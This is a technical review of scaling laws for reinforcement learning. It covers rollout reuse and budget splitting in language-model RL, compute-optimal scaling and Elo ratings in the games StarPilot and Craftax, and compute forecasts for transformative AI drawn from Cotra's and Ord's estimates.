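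Training on slightly stale rollouts, generated by an earlier version of the model, is one of the choices that mostly affect speed. This keeps the training GPUs from sitting idle while the slowest rollout finishes. In the older method, the model generates a large batch of rollouts and the program makes up to eight updates, each on a different part of the batch. In the newer method, the GPUs that generate rollouts receive new parameters as soon as an update finishes, even in the middle of an answer.

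The newer method approached a similar ceiling with less compute. Allowing training to run four or eight updates ahead of rollout generation worked equally well. Khatri and colleagues mostly describe the newer method as more efficient, although an appendix also credits it with a higher ceiling. Both methods train the model on each rollout only once, so accepting stale rollouts reduces waiting time but not the number of rollouts used.

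Khatri and colleagues measured performance against compute. They used a fixed set of problems, and the number of rollouts rose along with compute, so their curve does not show how data and compute trade off. They describe a law that also covers model size, pre-training compute and the amount of RL data as a natural next step.

### Larger models need less reinforcement learning

Scout, which uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the RL compute. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across five sizes of Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. In 54 experiments, they trained the models on 50,000 mathematics problems, ordered from easy to hard, and measured the error rate on 500 other problems from the same source.

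The larger models had lower error rates at every compute budget and after training on any given number of problems. They also improved faster. Training on ten times as many problems cut the error rate of the 14-billion-parameter base model by about 16 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for the smallest model. If the trend continued, halving the 14-billion-parameter model's error rate would take about 12,000 times as many problems.

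Kaplan and Hilton had already found that larger networks need less data, but their networks started from random parameters. A larger language model starts RL with a lower error rate because it learned more in pre-training, which took more compute. Part of the apparent saving in RL therefore comes from compute used in pre-training. Tan and colleagues say this is why they found no best model size for a given budget in RL, whereas pre-training has one.

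They also doubt that the gains from size continue indefinitely, because a larger model has fewer errors left to remove. When they trained each model until it stopped improving, the error rate fell with every increase in size but did not follow a power law. The largest model they trained has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest open models they used for comparison.

The experiments rank model sizes at equal compute or equal data, but they don't separate the effects of compute and data, so the fits can't show how much extra compute would make up for having fewer problems. For the 14-billion-parameter base model, the error rate falls as a power law, with exponent 0.068 in compute and 0.074 in the number of problems. The exponents are probably so close because a run that goes through more problems uses proportionally more compute.

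### Splitting a sampling budget

A developer with a fixed budget for writing rollouts has three ways to use it. Cheng and colleagues write the budget as

C = B_p × n × M

where B_p is the number of problems in each update, n is the number of rollouts per problem and M is the number of updates. Suppose that each update covers 32 problems. About a million rollouts will then last for 4,096 updates at 8 rollouts per problem, or for 64 updates at 512.

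Cheng and colleagues looked for the best split in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. They sorted problems into an easy set, which the starting model solved on 30 to 60 percent of attempts, and a hard set, which it solved on at most about 6 percent. They varied n from 8 to as many as 2,048, and raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size to keep training stable.

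The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. With few rollouts per problem, the pass rate rose quickly but stopped improving early, while with many it rose more slowly and kept improving for longer. On the easy set the best number reached 512, and using more rollouts did no better. On the hard set it levelled off at a smaller number, because very large numbers of rollouts used a lot of compute on problems that the model still couldn't solve, and those problems produce no learning signal.

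On the easy set, large groups of rollouts mainly made the model more reliable, raising the share of problems it solved in all four attempts. On the hard set, they helped it find rare correct solutions, which raised the share it solved at least once in four attempts.

On the easy set, changing the number of problems per update moved the final score by 1.9 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for the number of rollouts. On the hard set, the two had similar and fairly small effects. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the number of rollouts according to the budget, using the smallest number of problems that keeps training stable, and leaving the rest of the budget for updates.

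Theory would favour small groups and many updates if problems were independent, but an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. Some problems in the easy set ended training with a pass rate near zero, although the model had solved them in at least 30 percent of attempts at the start. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems, and Cheng and colleagues think this is why they perform better at large budgets.

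Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of rollouts per problem had little effect. They tested only 8 to 32 rollouts, and used fewer problems as rollouts increased to keep the batch size fixed. Both results can be right, since Cheng and colleagues found the largest gains far outside that range.

The *IsoCompute* experiments compare only ways of allocating compute. Cheng and colleagues measure compute in rollouts, so compute and rollout data are the same quantity and cannot be traded against each other.

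### Getting by with few problems

Developers can train on fewer problems by using more compute, and the initial reduction requires no extra compute. Tan and colleagues divided their training set into smaller subsets with the same mix of difficulty, then trained on each subset repeatedly until every run had made the same number of updates. A 7-billion-parameter model's error rate barely changed with up to 25 passes over each problem, but the model clearly overfitted at 100 passes.

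This is a fixed-performance comparison, and the only one in their study with an almost complete answer. The runs reached about the same error rate with a twenty-fifth of the problems, and because they made the same number of updates, they should have used about the same compute. Repeated text loses value much sooner. Chai and Xiong found that a token falls to half the value of a fresh one after about four to ten passes. Problems probably stay useful for longer because a language model writes new rollouts each time it returns to one, so only the question repeats. Khatri and colleagues also relied on this in their runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, which went through the problems roughly ten times.

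The other method does use extra compute. Tan and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem and found that 32 gave the lowest error rate for any given number of problems. A larger group gives a more accurate estimate of how good each rollout was. Smaller groups did better when the compute budget was small, and the best size grew with the budget, as Cheng and colleagues later found over a much wider range. Using more rollouts per problem is the closest counterpart to using a larger model to train on less text, but Tan and colleagues did not calculate how many problems each group size needs to reach the same error rate.

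Having too few problems also limits how much compute is useful. Cheng and colleagues compared training sets of 6,000 and 500 problems. With 6,000, the model kept benefiting from more rollouts per problem, up to 512. With 500, the benefit ended at 256, and at 512 the model overfitted and its score on other problems fell. Extra compute can replace many problems, but there is probably a minimum number for each level of performance, as there is for text.

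Choosing problems carefully can lower that number. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on only 100, 200 or 500 program-generated problems about counting, graphs and movement on a grid. Training on a mix of easy, medium and hard problems was up to five times as sample-efficient as training on easy ones. They caution that the harder problems differed from the easy ones in several ways, so difficulty alone may not explain the result. They also describe earlier work in which training on 1,400 selected mathematics problems worked as well as training on 8,500 unselected ones.

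Other researchers have gone much further:

- *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) reports competitive reasoning performance with as few as 16 training problems.
- *Beyond Variance* (2026) finds that two can be enough, if one is hard but solvable and the other is easy but the model sometimes gets it wrong.
- *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports gains in several subjects from a single problem.

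A model could not get such results by learning mathematics from those problems. It must already have most of the ability from pre-training, and RL probably teaches it to use that ability more consistently. The results are also compatible with the overfitting that Cheng and colleagues saw at 500 problems, because a model can gain a lot from one problem and still fall short of the best pass rate that thousands of problems allow.

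The apparent saving can also be misleading. According to the work on 16 problems, earlier methods had to train on a large dataset first to find out which problems to keep. A developer using one of those methods still needs the full set of problems, plus the compute to sort it. None of the results on one, two or 16 problems shows how the compute needed to reach a fixed pass rate changes with the number of problems.

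### Training on a rollout more than once

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes current practice as overwhelmingly on-policy, so programs usually discard rollouts after a few updates. Since writing takes so much of the compute, the possible saving from reuse is large. Suppose that writing takes 80 percent of the compute, training takes 20 percent, and every use of a rollout teaches the model as much as the first:

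| Uses of each rollout | Compute for the same number of updates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.28 |
| unlimited | 0.20 |

Here, a developer who uses each rollout only once uses more data and more compute than necessary to reach a given level of performance. Reusing rollouts reduces both until compute reaches its minimum. The amount of data used at that minimum depends on how fast old rollouts lose their value.

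Language model rollouts lose their usefulness for training much faster than a simulated robot's experience does. An off-policy agent can use its current value network to calculate a new target for an old interaction. GRPO calculates a rollout's advantage relative to a group written by an older version of the model, and the advantage can't be updated without generating the whole group again. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, give this as one reason why methods from classical RL don't transfer directly. The other is that a language model's behaviour changes quickly with each update, so even recent rollouts can be quite different from what it would write now.

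Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, worked out how much reuse is best. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a blog summary of their work, gives the theory. Let y be the average number of times the model trains on a rollout, and let μ be the compute for writing a rollout divided by the compute for training on it once. For a fixed compute budget, the part of the error that depends on y is proportional to

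1/y + k × y/μ

The first term falls with reuse, because each update averages over more rollouts and is less noisy. The second rises, because further training on the same few rollouts uses compute and adds little. The constant k is larger when the stored rollouts resemble each other and when the program stores fewer of them. The two terms are equal at the best value,

y = √(μ/k)

If writing a rollout takes four times as much compute as training on it and k is 1, the model should train on each rollout twice. Quadrupling the ratio of writing compute to training compute doubles the best amount of reuse. The theory includes a separate penalty for a rollout's age, which limits how long the program should keep it.

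In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, Arnal and colleagues changed the split of GPUs from six writing rollouts for every two training to five writing for every three training. If no GPU sits idle, the model then trains on each rollout about 1.8 times on average, and each update takes a third less compute. According to the blog summary, the best settings cut the compute for writing rollouts by up to 40 percent without reducing accuracy. The runs reached the same accuracy with different amounts of data and compute, so this is a fixed-performance comparison.

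The theory assumes stable updates, but careless reuse can make them unstable. Tian and colleagues found that reusing a fixed share of the previous step's rollouts slowed learning and lowered the final reward. In their own system, old rollouts make up at most half of a batch and are weighted half as much as new ones, so they contribute at most a third of the update.

Yoo and colleagues limited the age of reused rollouts and found that a limit of ten updates worked best. Their method uses every new rollout and adds old ones, preferring those with large advantages, such as a single correct answer in a group of wrong ones. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 0.6 points higher than with ordinary GRPO for models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and 1.7 points higher for a model with 4 billion. When they drew old and new rollouts from one pool instead, the 4-billion-parameter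 model did worse than with no reuse.

The gain at 4 billion parameters is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the agreement across three model sizes is better evidence than the result at any one size. Because the comparison uses equal numbers of new rollouts, it shows better performance from the same data, with some extra training compute, but not how many fewer rollouts a developer could use without losing performance.

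### When the environment is slow

A model that searches the web, runs code or works through a task over many turns has to wait for outside programs. Making the model more efficient doesn't reduce the time and money these programs add to each rollout, as with a robot or a game with a slow simulator. If μ in the formula for reuse includes the time and money spent running the environment, a slow environment makes more reuse worthwhile.

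Park and Chang (2026), in *Headroom-Drift Replay*, tested reuse on a task of this kind, in which a model answers questions by searching for information. Their method measures two things separately for each stored group of rollouts. The first is how much the model can still learn from the group, meaning how far it could still raise the probability of tokens in good attempts and lower it in bad ones. The second is how much the probabilities of those tokens have changed since the model wrote them. The method rejects groups whose probabilities have changed too much, and chooses from the rest in order of how much the model can still learn from them.

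The model trained with the stored groups did better than one trained on a larger number of fresh rollouts, and each update took less time. Careful selection mattered less than reuse. Average accuracy was 35.8 percent with selection and 35.5 percent with simple reuse, a difference that Park and Chang consider noise. The gap was wider for the best of 32 attempts, at 48.8 against 46.2 percent. In another test with a 7-billion-parameter model, selection raised average accuracy from 37.4 to 39.6 percent.

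Tian and colleagues compared systems by how quickly the reward rose. On programming tasks in which the model repeatedly tests and revises its code, their system processed 1.07 to 1.92 times as many tokens per second as the alternatives and reached similar rewards sooner. The token count overstates the benefit of reuse because it includes old rollouts that the model trains on again, so the time to reach a given reward is the better measure. Reuse explains only part of the speedup. The system also moves GPUs between generating rollouts and training as the workload changes, and in one mathematics experiment the share of time training GPUs sat idle fell from 56 to 16 percent.

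Like Arnal and colleagues, Tian and colleagues hold performance fixed by comparing at similar reward, but both measure hours on a particular cluster rather than how many times the model had to use the environment. Both systems also train on each rollout about twice at most. Rybkin and colleagues could fit a law for simulated robots because they measured the interactions needed at many UTD ratios, with agents that reuse each interaction hundreds of times. For language models, there is good evidence that using a rollout a second time saves compute, but little evidence of how much a tenth use would save.

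## Predicting large runs from small ones in two games, 2026

Earlier tests of whether scaling laws for reinforcement learning could predict larger runs were mild. Khatri and colleagues, for example, forecast a run twice as long as the part they had fitted. Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to predict the best training settings, the best model size and the final performance together. They fitted laws to small runs and checked them against runs with 10 and 100 times the compute.

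Their two games were StarPilot and Craftax, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced. In Craftax, the player starts on the surface of a randomly generated world, gathers materials, makes tools, fights, and climbs down through eight more floors to a final boss. There are 65 achievements, each worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points, for a total of 226. One of the designers, who knew the rules thoroughly, played for about five hours before completing them all.

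### Settings first, then model size

The agents learned with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy algorithm that uses each batch of experience once, so the only way to trade extra compute for less data was to use a larger network. Model size M is measured in training FLOPs per frame (one environment interaction), so total compute is C = MD, where D is the number of frames.

They first tuned the batch size and learning rate, trying 49 combinations on networks of four sizes at each of seven budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs. RL results vary a lot between random seeds, and the best combination may have scored highest just by chance, so they resampled the seeds 1,000 times, recorded the best combination each time, and fitted a power law to all of these. The best batch size grew as compute to the power 0.39 in StarPilot and 0.26 in Craftax, and the best learning rate hardly changed.

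To test these laws, the team fitted them using budgets up to 10¹⁶ FLOPs and predicted the settings for 10¹⁷. In StarPilot, the predicted settings gave an average return of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best combination in the grid. In Craftax, the returns were 63.5 and 64.8, respectively.

The team then compared model sizes at equal compute, as in the Chinchilla study, using settings given by the laws. At each of six budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOPs, they trained networks of several widths with ten seeds each and took the peak of a fitted parabola as the best size. They then tested whether a power law fitted to the peaks up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs could predict the peak at 10¹⁸.

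Unlike Hilton and colleagues, the team trained a separate run for every budget and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run.

### Elo ratings for a game with one player

Intrinsic performance can't forecast a score, so Zheng and colleagues adapted the Elo rating to games with one player.

The researchers set aside 1,024 instances of each game and had every trained agent play all of them. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on an instance won that instance, and a tie counted as half a win for each. Suppose one agent scores higher on 600 instances, lower on 400, and ties on 24. Its win rate is 612 out of 1,024, or about 60 percent, which corresponds to a rating gap of 69 points. The researchers then used a standard statistical model to find the ratings that best fit all the win rates at once, and subtracted the rating of an agent that acts at random, so that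 random play rates 0.

The rating depends only on which agent scored more, not by how much, so uneven rewards don't distort it. In Craftax, one new achievement can add 8 points and another 1, regardless of how hard each is to learn. Return also has a maximum, so a straight line fitted to it must eventually predict an impossible score.

The team fitted straight lines to performance against the logarithm of compute, measuring performance by Elo rating and, separately, by return. The return line fitted the small StarPilot runs well but predicted the large ones poorly, and in Craftax it didn't fit even the small runs. The Elo lines fitted both games, rising by 241 points for every tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and by 224 in Craftax. At those rates, an agent should outscore one trained with a tenth of its compute on about four instances in five.

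A rating has meaning only relative to the other agents in the group. The largest Craftax run had a forecast rating of 2,267, but a developer can't work out from that how many floors the agent will clear.

### Predictions at 10 and 100 times the compute

| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Best FLOPs per frame grows as compute to the power | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Best number of frames grows as compute to the power | 0.56 | 0.57 |
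| Error in the predicted best size at 10¹⁸ FLOPs | +31% | +3% |
| Elo at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, predicted and actual best | 1,152 and 1,111 | 2,043 and 2,088 |
| Elo at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, predicted and actual | 1,393 and 1,312 | 2,267 and 2,186 |

With ten times the compute, the best network uses about 2.7 times as many FLOPs per frame and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames. Data therefore grow somewhat faster than model size, whereas in the Chinchilla law the two grow at about the same rate. The coefficients differ between the two games much more than the exponents do. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the best StarPilot run uses about 2.7 billion frames and the best Craftax run about 38 billion.

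Hilton and colleagues had found exponents of 0.54 and 0.65 for model size in StarPilot's two modes. Zheng and colleagues found a lower value, as Hoffmann had compared with Kaplan, and the cause may be the same, since both later teams trained a separate run for each budget. Both new exponents are near the 0.5 that Hilton and colleagues suggested might hold everywhere, but Zheng and colleagues give no margins of error for them. Czech and colleagues also showed, for language models, that fitting parabolas can give the wrong best size.

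The StarPilot exponent may still be too high. The law overestimated the best size by 31 percent at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. If it was right at 10¹⁷, the best size grew only as compute to the power 0.32 over that tenfold increase. The overestimate hardly affected performance. The network of the predicted size rated 8 points below the best, a gap that about 8 percent more compute would close according to the Elo line.

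That comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring how much compute can replace a given amount of data. The oversized network trained on 24 percent fewer frames than the best one. With 8 percent more compute, it would have matched the best network while using about 18 percent fewer frames. Under Hilton and colleagues' law for StarPilot's hard mode, the same saving would take about 2 percent more compute. But an 8-point gap is too small to measure reliably here, because in Craftax a network 3 percent larger than the best size rated 25 points lower. The published laws give the compute-optimal point at each budget but not how steeply compute rises when a developer uses less data.

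At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, both runs fell about 80 points short of the forecast. An agent with the predicted rating would outscore the actual one about 61 percent of the time. The runs reached ratings that the lines predict for about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, less than half of what they used. In Craftax, the tenfold increase from 10¹⁸ added 98 points, while the line predicts 224. The team trained only one network size per game at this budget, so they can't tell whether the shortfall came from a poor choice of size or settings or from shrinking gains from compute.

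### A record with 34 times the data

The largest Craftax run still set a record, with 54.0 percent of the maximum reward, or about 122 points. Zheng and colleagues give 20.6 percent as the previous best, from Gautier Hamon's 2024 program *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*, which trains a transformer with PPO. Others had done about as well:

- Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, had a language model write practice levels for the agent and reached a return of 48.55, or 21.5 percent.
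- Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, replaced the language model with hand-written rules and reached 20.7 percent.

The record agent trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for Hamon's. At five steps a second, the pace at which the designers of Craftax played, that is more than 850 years of play. Zheng and colleagues explain that they aimed for the best use of compute and not of data. Among agents built to use little data, the one in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) learns a model of the game and practises inside it. The following table compares agents by the number of interactions:

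| Agent | Interactions | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a learned model of the game | 1 million | 5.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, ordinary PPO | 2 billion | 18.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, with practice levels | 2 billion | 20.7% |
| Hamon's transformer | 4 billion | 20.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 10¹⁷ FLOPs | about 10 billion | 29% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 135 billion | 54.0% |

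The 29 percent comes from the best settings in the tuning experiment, and the number of frames in that row follows from applying the size law to the budget.

That row suggests that the record didn't come from a bigger budget alone. Hamon's page describes a transformer with 5 million parameters. At six operations per parameter, a single training pass over 4 billion frames takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The A2C agent scored considerably higher with a smaller network and more than twice as many frames, and it probably used no more compute than that. Its developer used more data to save compute, which reverses the usual trade. But the two agents also differ in algorithm and network design, so they are not two points on one fixed-performance curve.

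More frames don't help every agent. Matthews and colleagues' strongest 2024 agent barely improved when they trained it for 10 billion interactions instead of 1 billion. Zheng and colleagues enlarged the network and the batches along with the data, following their scaling laws.

The recipe also relies on a simulator that takes very little compute. Craftax runs on the same chip as the network, and a run of a billion interactions can finish in an hour on one GPU. The formula C = MD leaves out the game's own compute, and a slower game would favour a larger network and fewer frames.

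Choosing the algorithm is a separate problem. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, found that the algorithms that rank highest with little data don't necessarily rank highest with a lot of it. So A2C's record with 135 billion interactions doesn't mean it is the right choice for a developer limited to a million.

### When a smaller network overtakes a larger one

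Under every law described so far, the best model size rises steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues found an exception in Craftax at small budgets. The larger of two networks did better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger again at 10¹⁵. Over part of this range, the best use of extra compute was to shrink the network and collect many more frames.

They trace the reversal to the rules of the game. On most floors, the player must defeat eight enemies before the way down opens. On the surface, it is open from the start but surrounded by stone inside a mountain. Fighting is easier to learn than getting through the stone, so agents learn it first. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOPs, agents of either size rarely reached the dungeon, the first floor below the surface, and improved mostly by fighting better. By 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, they had learned to enter the dungeon, which is worth more than fighting,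 and had largely stopped fighting on the way.

An agent needs more capacity to add a skill, but it can reuse its existing capacity when it replaces one skill with another. In the second case, the smaller network has the advantage because it can train on more frames with the same compute.

Zheng and colleagues connect the swap to ray interference, a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) described in *Ray Interference*. In their toy version, an agent meets one of two situations and picks one of two actions. A different action is right in each situation, and the right one earns a reward of 1. Two things then go wrong together:

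- The agent learns only from its own choices. If it rarely picks the right action in some situation, it rarely sees the reward there and learns slowly.
- The two situations share a parameter, so an update that makes an action more likely in one also makes it more likely in the other, where it is wrong.

Let J₁ and J₂ be the agent's chances of choosing correctly in the two situations. Its first skill gets worse whenever

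2 × J₁(1 − J₁) < J₂(1 − J₂)

Suppose the agent is right 10 percent of the time in the first situation and 30 percent in the second. The left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.21, so the first skill declines while the second improves. As the second skill nears perfection, the right side approaches zero and the first skill starts to recover. By then the agent almost never makes the right choice in the first situation, so recovery is very slow and the learning curve flattens. With eight situations, each flat stretch lasts exponentially longer than the one before.

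Removing either cause solves the problem. Separate networks for the two situations don't interfere with each other, and in supervised learning the network gets the right answer with every example, however badly it is performing.

The toy problem matches Craftax only partially, because its agent ends up with both skills, while the Craftax agents gave up one they already had. Matthews and colleagues noticed something similar in 2024, when their strongest agents defeated fewer zombies as training went on. They explained this as a sensible trade, because zombies live only on the surface and the better rewards are underground. The main evidence for the new explanation is the rates at which agents complete achievements, and these fit both explanations. Placing a trained agent next to a zombie would help distinguish the two, since an agent that had merely changed its priorities should still be able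 to fight.

### From one reversal to all environments

Zheng and colleagues conclude that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary RL environments. Elsewhere they make a weaker claim, that a single universal law may not apply to all environments. Their results support the weaker claim much better, since both of their games have scaling laws. In Craftax, the reversal happened below the range they used to fit the size law, and that law then predicted the best size at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to within 3 percent. But the reversal shows that a law fitted to the smallest runs could have predicted a trend in the wrong direction.

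The same thing could happen at larger budgets whenever an agent finds a richer source of reward that makes an older skill unnecessary. This particular mechanism seems limited to the surface, though, because on later floors the agent has to fight to continue.

Board games provide independent evidence that a game's rules can break a scaling law. In Oware, larger AlphaZero networks eventually played worse. Neumann and Gros found that the largest network learned to judge early positions, then got worse at it late in training while it kept improving on endings. They suggest that the network forgets early positions because their estimated values keep changing, whereas the value of an ending is nearly fixed. Here too an agent lost an earlier skill, but the loss appeared in the largest networks and didn't reverse within the range of sizes they trained.

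Results from two games are weak evidence for a shared exponent, though they can disprove a universal law. The exponents, 0.44 and 0.43, are close for games that look so different, but both come from one algorithm, networks of fixed depth, and simulators that produce billions of frames. In simulated robot tasks, Fu and colleagues found that the best way to divide a growing budget varied by task. Some tasks required precise choices of network size and updates per interaction, while others tolerated a wide range.

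A2C also uses each frame only once, so the study doesn't show how reusing experience would change the exponents. Reuse might remove the reversal. In Schaul and colleagues' toy problem, the flat stretches disappeared when the agent learned from randomly chosen actions instead of its own. Zheng and colleagues leave the comparison with other algorithms to future work.

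## Forecasts built on these laws, 2020 to 2026

Zheng and colleagues made forecasts for StarPilot and Craftax up to 100 times beyond the runs they had fitted. Forecasters of advanced AI have extrapolated the same kind of law much further, to models more than a thousand times larger than GPT-3. Their estimates depend on how much data such a model would need, and therefore on whether laws measured on text also hold for an agent that learns by acting.

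### A model the size of a brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, one that could make the economy grow about ten times faster. She took the model's size from the human brain and its training data from a scaling law:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, the amount of experience a person has in one second. For a language model, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, equates a subjective second with reading three or four words. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶ FLOPs, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. She based this on the fairly steady amount of compute per parameter in networks of a given design. K × P^α is the number of data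 points a model of that size needs.

H is the effective horizon length, the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. A language model gets feedback on every token it predicts, so its horizon is a second or less. An agent that gets feedback only after a year of work might need a year of experience for every data point.

In one of her examples, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8. For a brain-sized model, these values give

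compute = 10¹⁶ × H × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10³⁰ × H

with H in seconds. A horizon of 32 seconds gives 2 × 10³² FLOPs, and a horizon of one year gives 2 × 10³⁸, a million times as much. Cotra's own medians, which allow for a range of values for every input, are 10³¹ FLOPs for horizons of around half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ for around nine hours and 10³⁸ for around a year. According to CeSIA, she gave these cases weights of 15, 30 and 20 percent. The rest went to other anchors, such as the compute that evolution used to produce the brain.

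She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Evolution probably selected for that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so training might need feedback over similar periods.

### How much the exponent matters

The exponent α follows from the best way to split a compute budget between model size and data. If the best model size grows as compute to the power a, data must grow as compute to the power 1 − a, so α equals (1 − a)/a. Cotra's 0.8 corresponds to a = 0.56, between the values that Hoffmann and Kaplan measured.

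K and α can't vary independently, because the law has to agree with runs that researchers have already done. The table below therefore assumes that every version of the law agrees for a model the size of GPT-3, then extrapolates to Cotra's model, which is about 1,700 times larger:

| Source of the exponent | a | α | FLOPs, 32-second horizon | FLOPs, one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton and colleagues, highest (digit labelling) | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³⁶ |
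| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.37 | 8 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10³⁶ |
| Cotra's example | 0.56 | 0.8 | 2 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.50 | 1 | 9 × 10³² | 9 × 10³⁸ |
| Hilton and colleagues, lowest (FruitBot) | 0.40 | 1.5 | 4 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10⁴⁰ |

Replacing Kaplan's exponent with Hoffmann's raises the estimate about a hundredfold. The estimate varies by a factor of about 11,000 across the full range of RL exponents, still less than the factor of a million between the two horizons.

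In their 2023 paper, Hilton and colleagues discussed what their results mean for Cotra's framework. Their RL exponents are similar to those of models that generate text or images, which supports using one form of law for both. The coefficients are a bigger problem, because training length differs 2,000-fold between Dota 2 and digit labelling, compared with about 20-fold between small images and language. Cotra's formula puts such differences between tasks into H, and the Dota 2 result suggests that H can be very large.

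Cotra defined H so that the data requirement rises in proportion to it. In the digit-labelling experiment, only part of the data requirement rose with the horizon, and the rest stayed constant. According to one reply in *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, an online discussion of the paper, this means that a long horizon raises the forecast's compute requirement less than proportionally, but rare rewards, which the experiment didn't test, could raise it again.

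Hilton and colleagues also warn that a forecast like Cotra's is very sensitive to small errors in the exponent α. Their largest Dota 2 network had 134 million parameters. In an extrapolation from that size to Cotra's model, an error of 0.1 in α changes the compute estimate by a factor of more than four.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch, is more pessimistic about using horizons, and tentatively concludes that they can't give usable estimates of the compute for transformative AI. A model can learn most of what it needs for a task from easier or related tasks. Running a company takes months or years, but someone learning to do it gets a lot of feedback much sooner. A naive estimate that ignores this would put its horizon up to eight orders of magnitude above that of balancing a pole, which gives feedback within a second. Measuring the horizon directly would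 take careful experiments of the kind that even OpenAI's scaling team got wrong in 2020. Epoch AI similarly criticizes the whole framework for having so many free variables that its range of answers is extremely wide.

### Agents compared with people

Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn as efficiently as a person, and Hilton and colleagues roughly estimated how far their agents were from that. They compared people with a network of unlimited width, which needs the least experience under their scaling law.

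A person playing StarPilot slowed to three frames a second can reach an average return of about 20 after a few episodes, or around ten minutes of play. The unlimited network would need 18 million interactions, about 10,000 times as many as the person. The researchers call this comparison unfair because much of the difficulty in StarPilot is learning to recognise basic visual features, which people can already do.

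On Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues crudely estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play as well as the unlimited network does after 5 billion interactions, so the network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much experience. This may be a fairer comparison, since the Dota 2 agent reads a structured description of the game instead of images, and the game is harder. People still start with many useful intuitions, while all the agents started from random parameters. The researchers expect the gap to be smaller for models with pre-training.

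Under their law, a larger network can't close the gap, because the comparison already assumes a network of unlimited size. Reusing experience might close much of it, at least in some games. BBF, the off-policy Atari agent, also started from scratch and roughly matched the average score of a human tester after the same two hours of play.

### How the 2020 forecast has fared

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with later measurements by Epoch. Her assumptions about spending growth and chip prices were close, but she put algorithmic progress at about 30 percent a year, far below the 200 percent that Epoch measured. Over five years, progress of 30 percent a year makes the same amount of compute 3.7 times as effective, while 200 percent makes it 243 times as effective.

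This error concerns how quickly developers approach the compute requirement. Nobody can check the requirement itself until someone trains a transformative model, and later forecasts have inherited its uncertainty. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two well-known successors, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, took their training requirements from the same method and added a model of how AI would speed up its own development.

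### Ord's estimate for language models

By 2025, forecasters had evidence from language models that companies had trained with RL. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord compared using compute for RL training with using it for inference (running the finished model). More inference compute usually means the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

Companies keep most of their training curves secret, so Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, read the slopes from charts that OpenAI had published. The charts for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, plot accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against the logarithm of compute. Accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 percent with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with 100 times the RL compute. Because the RL line is roughly half as steep, the same gain takes twice as many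 tenfold increases, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the RL compute.

A later chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Taken literally, the two charts imply compute increases of roughly 4,000-fold and 7,000-fold for a rise from 20 to 80 percent, so Ord's 10,000 is a rounded figure. Comparisons between models also fit that figure. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens.

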